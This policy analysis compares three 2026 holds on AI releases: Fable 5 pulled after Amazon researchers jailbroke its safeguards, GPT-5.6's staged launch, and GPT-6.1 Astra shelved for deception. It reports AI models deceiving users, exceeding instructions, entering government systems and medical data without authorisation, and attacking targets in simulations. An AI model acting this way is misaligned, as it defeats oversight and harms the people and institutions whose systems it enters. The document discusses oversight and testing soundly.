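Whoever imposes a hold should give a reason specific enough for an engineer to work on, such as a safeguard that lets one known prompt through, rather than citing "a national security concern".

The fix should then address the reason for the hold. For a jailbreak, it may be a new filter or more training. When the reason is an unexpected capability, there is usually nothing to repair, so the hold should end when circumstances have changed enough. For example, the safeguards may have passed a hard test, the companies at risk may have patched their systems, or a downloadable model may now have the same capability.

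Someone other than the developer should test the fix and publish the result under their own name, with the number of attempts. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts with a jailbreak, they can be 95% confident that a filter blocks more than 99% of such attempts only if four or fewer get through. With 100 attempts, they couldn't be that confident even if the filter blocked every one.

Many holds will end in stages, or with conditions such as extra reporting. Like the hold itself, each condition needs its own end date.

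Finally, the decision needs a written record of who made it, what evidence they used, who disagreed, and what would bring the hold back. A court or congressional committee can check the record, and the next developer can use it to learn what will satisfy the government.

In the earlier example, testers found the industrial software jailbreak 12 days before launch. If the fix took 18 days and the retest took 2, the hold would end 8 days after the planned launch. The record might look like this, though the retest figures are invented.

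| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | With the jailbreak, the model completed 11 of 20 attack tasks. The best downloadable model completed three. |
| Fix | A new filter, in the version the developer will release |
| Retest | A second team made 1,000 attempts. Three got through, none with usable code. The filter wrongly blocks 1.5% of harmless coding requests, up from 1%. |
| Conditions | For 60 days, the developer reports any new way past the filter within a day |
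| Decision | The names of the officials responsible, the date, any written dissent, and the result that would bring the hold back |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: three days on the market

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

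In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and met no objection.

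Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards after the launch, when the public was already using the model. The case therefore tests how a government responds to an outside report rather than to a bad result from its own evaluation.

The table gives the hours in Eastern time. Most of them come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

| When | What happened | Whose account |
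|---|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11, night | Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. | Unnamed sources |
| Friday, June 12, early | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official |
| 1 pm | Officials phoned to give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details | An Anthropic source |
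| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrived | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lost access to Fable | Axios |

The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter, which did not describe the flaw. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, though the company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The letter barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to cut off all its users.

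### The government's account and Anthropic's

Officials don't accept that they acted without warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", dismissed the finding as isolated, and would have avoided the order if it had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This is compatible with Anthropic's complaint, since officials may well have spent the morning asking for a withdrawal without providing the technical details that would have persuaded the company to agree.

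The government also had a reasonable argument on the substance. Only safeguards kept Fable's users from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. An official told Axios that other models did not match Mythos, so a gap in Fable's safeguards could matter more than the same gap in a weaker model. The warning was also credible because Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had a financial reason to keep quiet.

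Anthropic argues that the jailbreak exposed no unusual capability. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The order left the OpenAI and Moonshot models on the market.

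Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the response seemed "way out of line" with the Amazon report. Hers is the only named outside opinion in the Axios account, and she read the report at Anthropic's invitation.

The two sides disagree about how far the technique could have gone. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets only those probably harmless requests through, while a serious one gets dangerous requests through. Anthropic classified Amazon's technique as minor. That fits what the report contained, but results on easy tasks don't show whether the technique would work on hard ones. The obvious test was to try it on tasks that only a Mythos-class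 model can do, such as chaining several exploits together. If anyone ran that test, neither side has published the result.

Given what officials knew that Friday, a pause of a few days was defensible. How they went about it was much harder to defend, because nobody can fix a flaw in 90 minutes if it hasn't been described to them. Anthropic probably had a better option than refusing. Fable already passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the company could have offered to send all security-related coding requests to that model over the weekend while both sides studied the report.

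### How the June hold ended

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and other executives met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and senior officials. People who spoke to Bloomberg said Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, which helped reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. That is the right principle, but they never said publicly what would count as doing so.

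On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes his letter. He cited "significant progress" and wrote that he had evaluated the "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching the wrong hands, and found appropriate safeguards in place. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Bove reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Fable 5 stayed under the controls.

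Restoring the less protected model first was sensible because its recipients were government-approved defenders and the reported flaw was in the public version's safeguards. Restoring access for Anthropic's foreign staff on the first day would have been even more sensible, since the company might have needed them for the repair.

The letter's terms were poor. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and he set no end date. A hospital that planned its defences around Mythos 5 could have lost access again the next week without any new finding about the model.

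The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then its new filter was ready. The company did not say how many attempts the reported block rate of more than 99% was based on, but it wrote that the rare answers that got through lacked the detail an attacker would need.

Anthropic also published no rate for the filter's false alarms on harmless coding requests. A user who triggers one still gets an answer, but it is a weaker one from Opus 4.8, along with a notice. Whether the fix was worth this drawback depends on the earlier disagreement. If the technique reached only the safety margin, the fix made Fable slightly worse at legitimate work and prevented very little dangerous use.

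CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones, as an independent retest should. But the public knows the outcome only from Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Because that verdict describes both sets in the same terms, it doesn't explain why the hold was necessary or why the new filter ended it. A short statement from CAISI giving the bypass rate before and after the fix would have explained both.

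Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside officials. It will show officials its threat intelligence reports before publication, set aside computing power for government testing, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. Lutnick's June 26 letter mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, so it isn't clear whether the promises were conditions for lifting the hold. Anthropic announced no end date for any of them.

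Anthropic had written on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The hold partly met that standard. The fix addressed a specific flaw, a government body retested it, and the most useful customers got access back early. But the Commerce Department's letter did not set out the evidence, the terms depended on one official, and Bloomberg's reporters could not find out which steps had satisfied the government in June.

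### GPT-5.6: a limited launch

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. One was the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the other was the Office of the National Cyber Director. The request was less of a surprise than the one to Anthropic because, according to a source who spoke to Axios, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before June 12. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

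No public account mentions a test result that prompted the request. The source said the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. That is a reason to test a model carefully, but a poor reason for a hold, because a developer can't fix its model's general level of ability and can't tell when it has done enough.

OpenAI began the limited launch on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them. OpenAI expected to add customers the following week and to release the models generally within weeks. The head of one start-up wrote that he had already been testing GPT-5.6 for months, so a hold that began at launch came too late to control all access.

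OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the Critical cyber threshold in its safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had used 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against its own safeguards, and planned two more weeks of attacks by people. For risky conversations, a larger model would check Sol's answers and could withhold them.

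This evidence showed that the model fell below OpenAI's own threshold, but officials were worried about anything comparable to Mythos. OpenAI had described the model as "competitive with" Mythos on one important cyber benchmark. A model could therefore pass OpenAI's test and still be one the government wanted to hold back. An agreed stop criterion would have avoided this mismatch.

On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 widely, after further testing by CAISI and meetings with officials. OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington throughout to answer questions, which probably shortened the hold by days. It released the model widely on July 9, 13 days after the limited release (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

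A White House official rejected the description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which OpenAI made "many changes", but that he did not say what they were. He was content with government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

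The process was quick. The government published no test results and officially made no decision, so outsiders cannot judge whether the process was fair. The next developer also cannot find out which of the many changes mattered.

Even so, the limited launch did much less damage than the Fable shutdown. Lutnick and OpenAI were talking before the launch, so few customers had come to depend on the model, and OpenAI could tell customers roughly when to expect it.

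It also covered only outside customers. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, came days after the wide release and began in an internal evaluation, so no list of approved customers could have prevented it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a developer stops itself

OpenAI slowed down GPT-6 Astra in August. It released the model in stages from September 3, beginning with a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

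The Wall Street Journal broke the news on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

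The two problems are worse together. An agent that exceeds its instructions is easier to catch if it reports honestly what it did.

These are alignment failings, which call for a different kind of ending because a filter can't reliably remove a tendency to deceive, as it can block a known jailbreak. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the underlying base model, planned to use it for future versions of GPT-6, and worked on the failings. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, so the hold on the earlier model never ended in the ordinary sense.

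Replacing a model is a legitimate response to a bad result, but it makes the retest more important. The successor should take the tests its predecessor failed. It should also take new tests the developer hasn't seen, because training a model until it passes a deception test may only teach it to recognise the test. Outside testers are better placed to set these new tests. AISI's published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on its cyber ranges measured hacking skill, which doesn't show whether the model deceives its users.

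OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a launch shortly before its annual developer conference and for naming the two failings plainly. It had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

OpenAI was less clear about its standard for stopping a model, and its reported statements included no scores or passing mark. It had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, which ran the supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations. That model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but AISI's Robert Kirk pointed out that it also attacked targets it had said were real. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been considerably worse, since Jain described it as more prone to deception than earlier models, but outsiders can't tell how much worse a model has to be before OpenAI stops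 it.

It is also unclear from the September statements whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model. OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra and similar models must pass before internal use. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe internally as well as for customers. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed the internal evaluation and then failed the one for release, OpenAI should explain why it set a less strict standard for its own computers, where an agent may have more access than on a customer's.

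Jackson thinks the decision was right but that a private company shouldn't have made it. He notes that users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models and that competitors might use the delay to get ahead. He also points out that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data, which is a reason not to rely on the company to vouch for its own tests.

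His conclusion seems right for the decision to release a model, but a developer should always be free to hold one back without anyone's permission. The outside check should come at the end of the hold, when the developer has the most to gain from deciding that the problem is solved.

### The three cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | Amazon researchers, after release | Nobody reported a specific flaw. Officials cited the model's general capability. | OpenAI, in its own tests before release |
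| Who decided | The commerce secretary | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | OpenAI |
| Notice given | 90 minutes by phone, according to Anthropic, after hours of talks, according to an official | Discussions before launch | Public confirmation before the planned October launch |
| Reason stated | National security, with no details in the letter | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source | Deception, and going beyond instructions |
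| Retest | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported the result. | CAISI did further tests. The results are not public. | A successor replaced the model |
| Length of hold | 14 days for approved Mythos users, 18 for the controls on Fable | 13 days | Permanent, with a successor in November |
| Conditions | A list of approved users that Lutnick could change at will, and open-ended commitments by Anthropic | Approved customers only, until the wide release | None from outside |

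OpenAI gave the clearest reason of the three cases when it shelved its own model, but that decision had the least outside checking. The government gave Fable's developer the least explanation, though it arranged the only before-and-after test that has been publicly described. A better procedure would combine a plain statement of what was wrong, like OpenAI's, with a retest by CAISI, which would publish the results.

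In the short holds of June and July, two weeks was enough to build a filter, test it and restore access for the first users, so a law allowing a 30-day hold with one renewal would probably cover most safeguard failures. Alignment failures may take longer to fix, as OpenAI needed until November to produce a successor.

Both government holds also ended after company leaders had spoken directly with Lutnick. Anthropic sent a co-founder to see him, and Altman dealt with both Lutnick and the treasury secretary. OpenAI could also afford to station experts in Washington. A start-up with forty employees and a newly dangerous model may not get such meetings or attention, and its hold could last much longer for no technical reason. Published criteria would help such a company most, particularly if CAISI's staff could certify that a fix had passed and the commerce secretary had to respond by a deadline.
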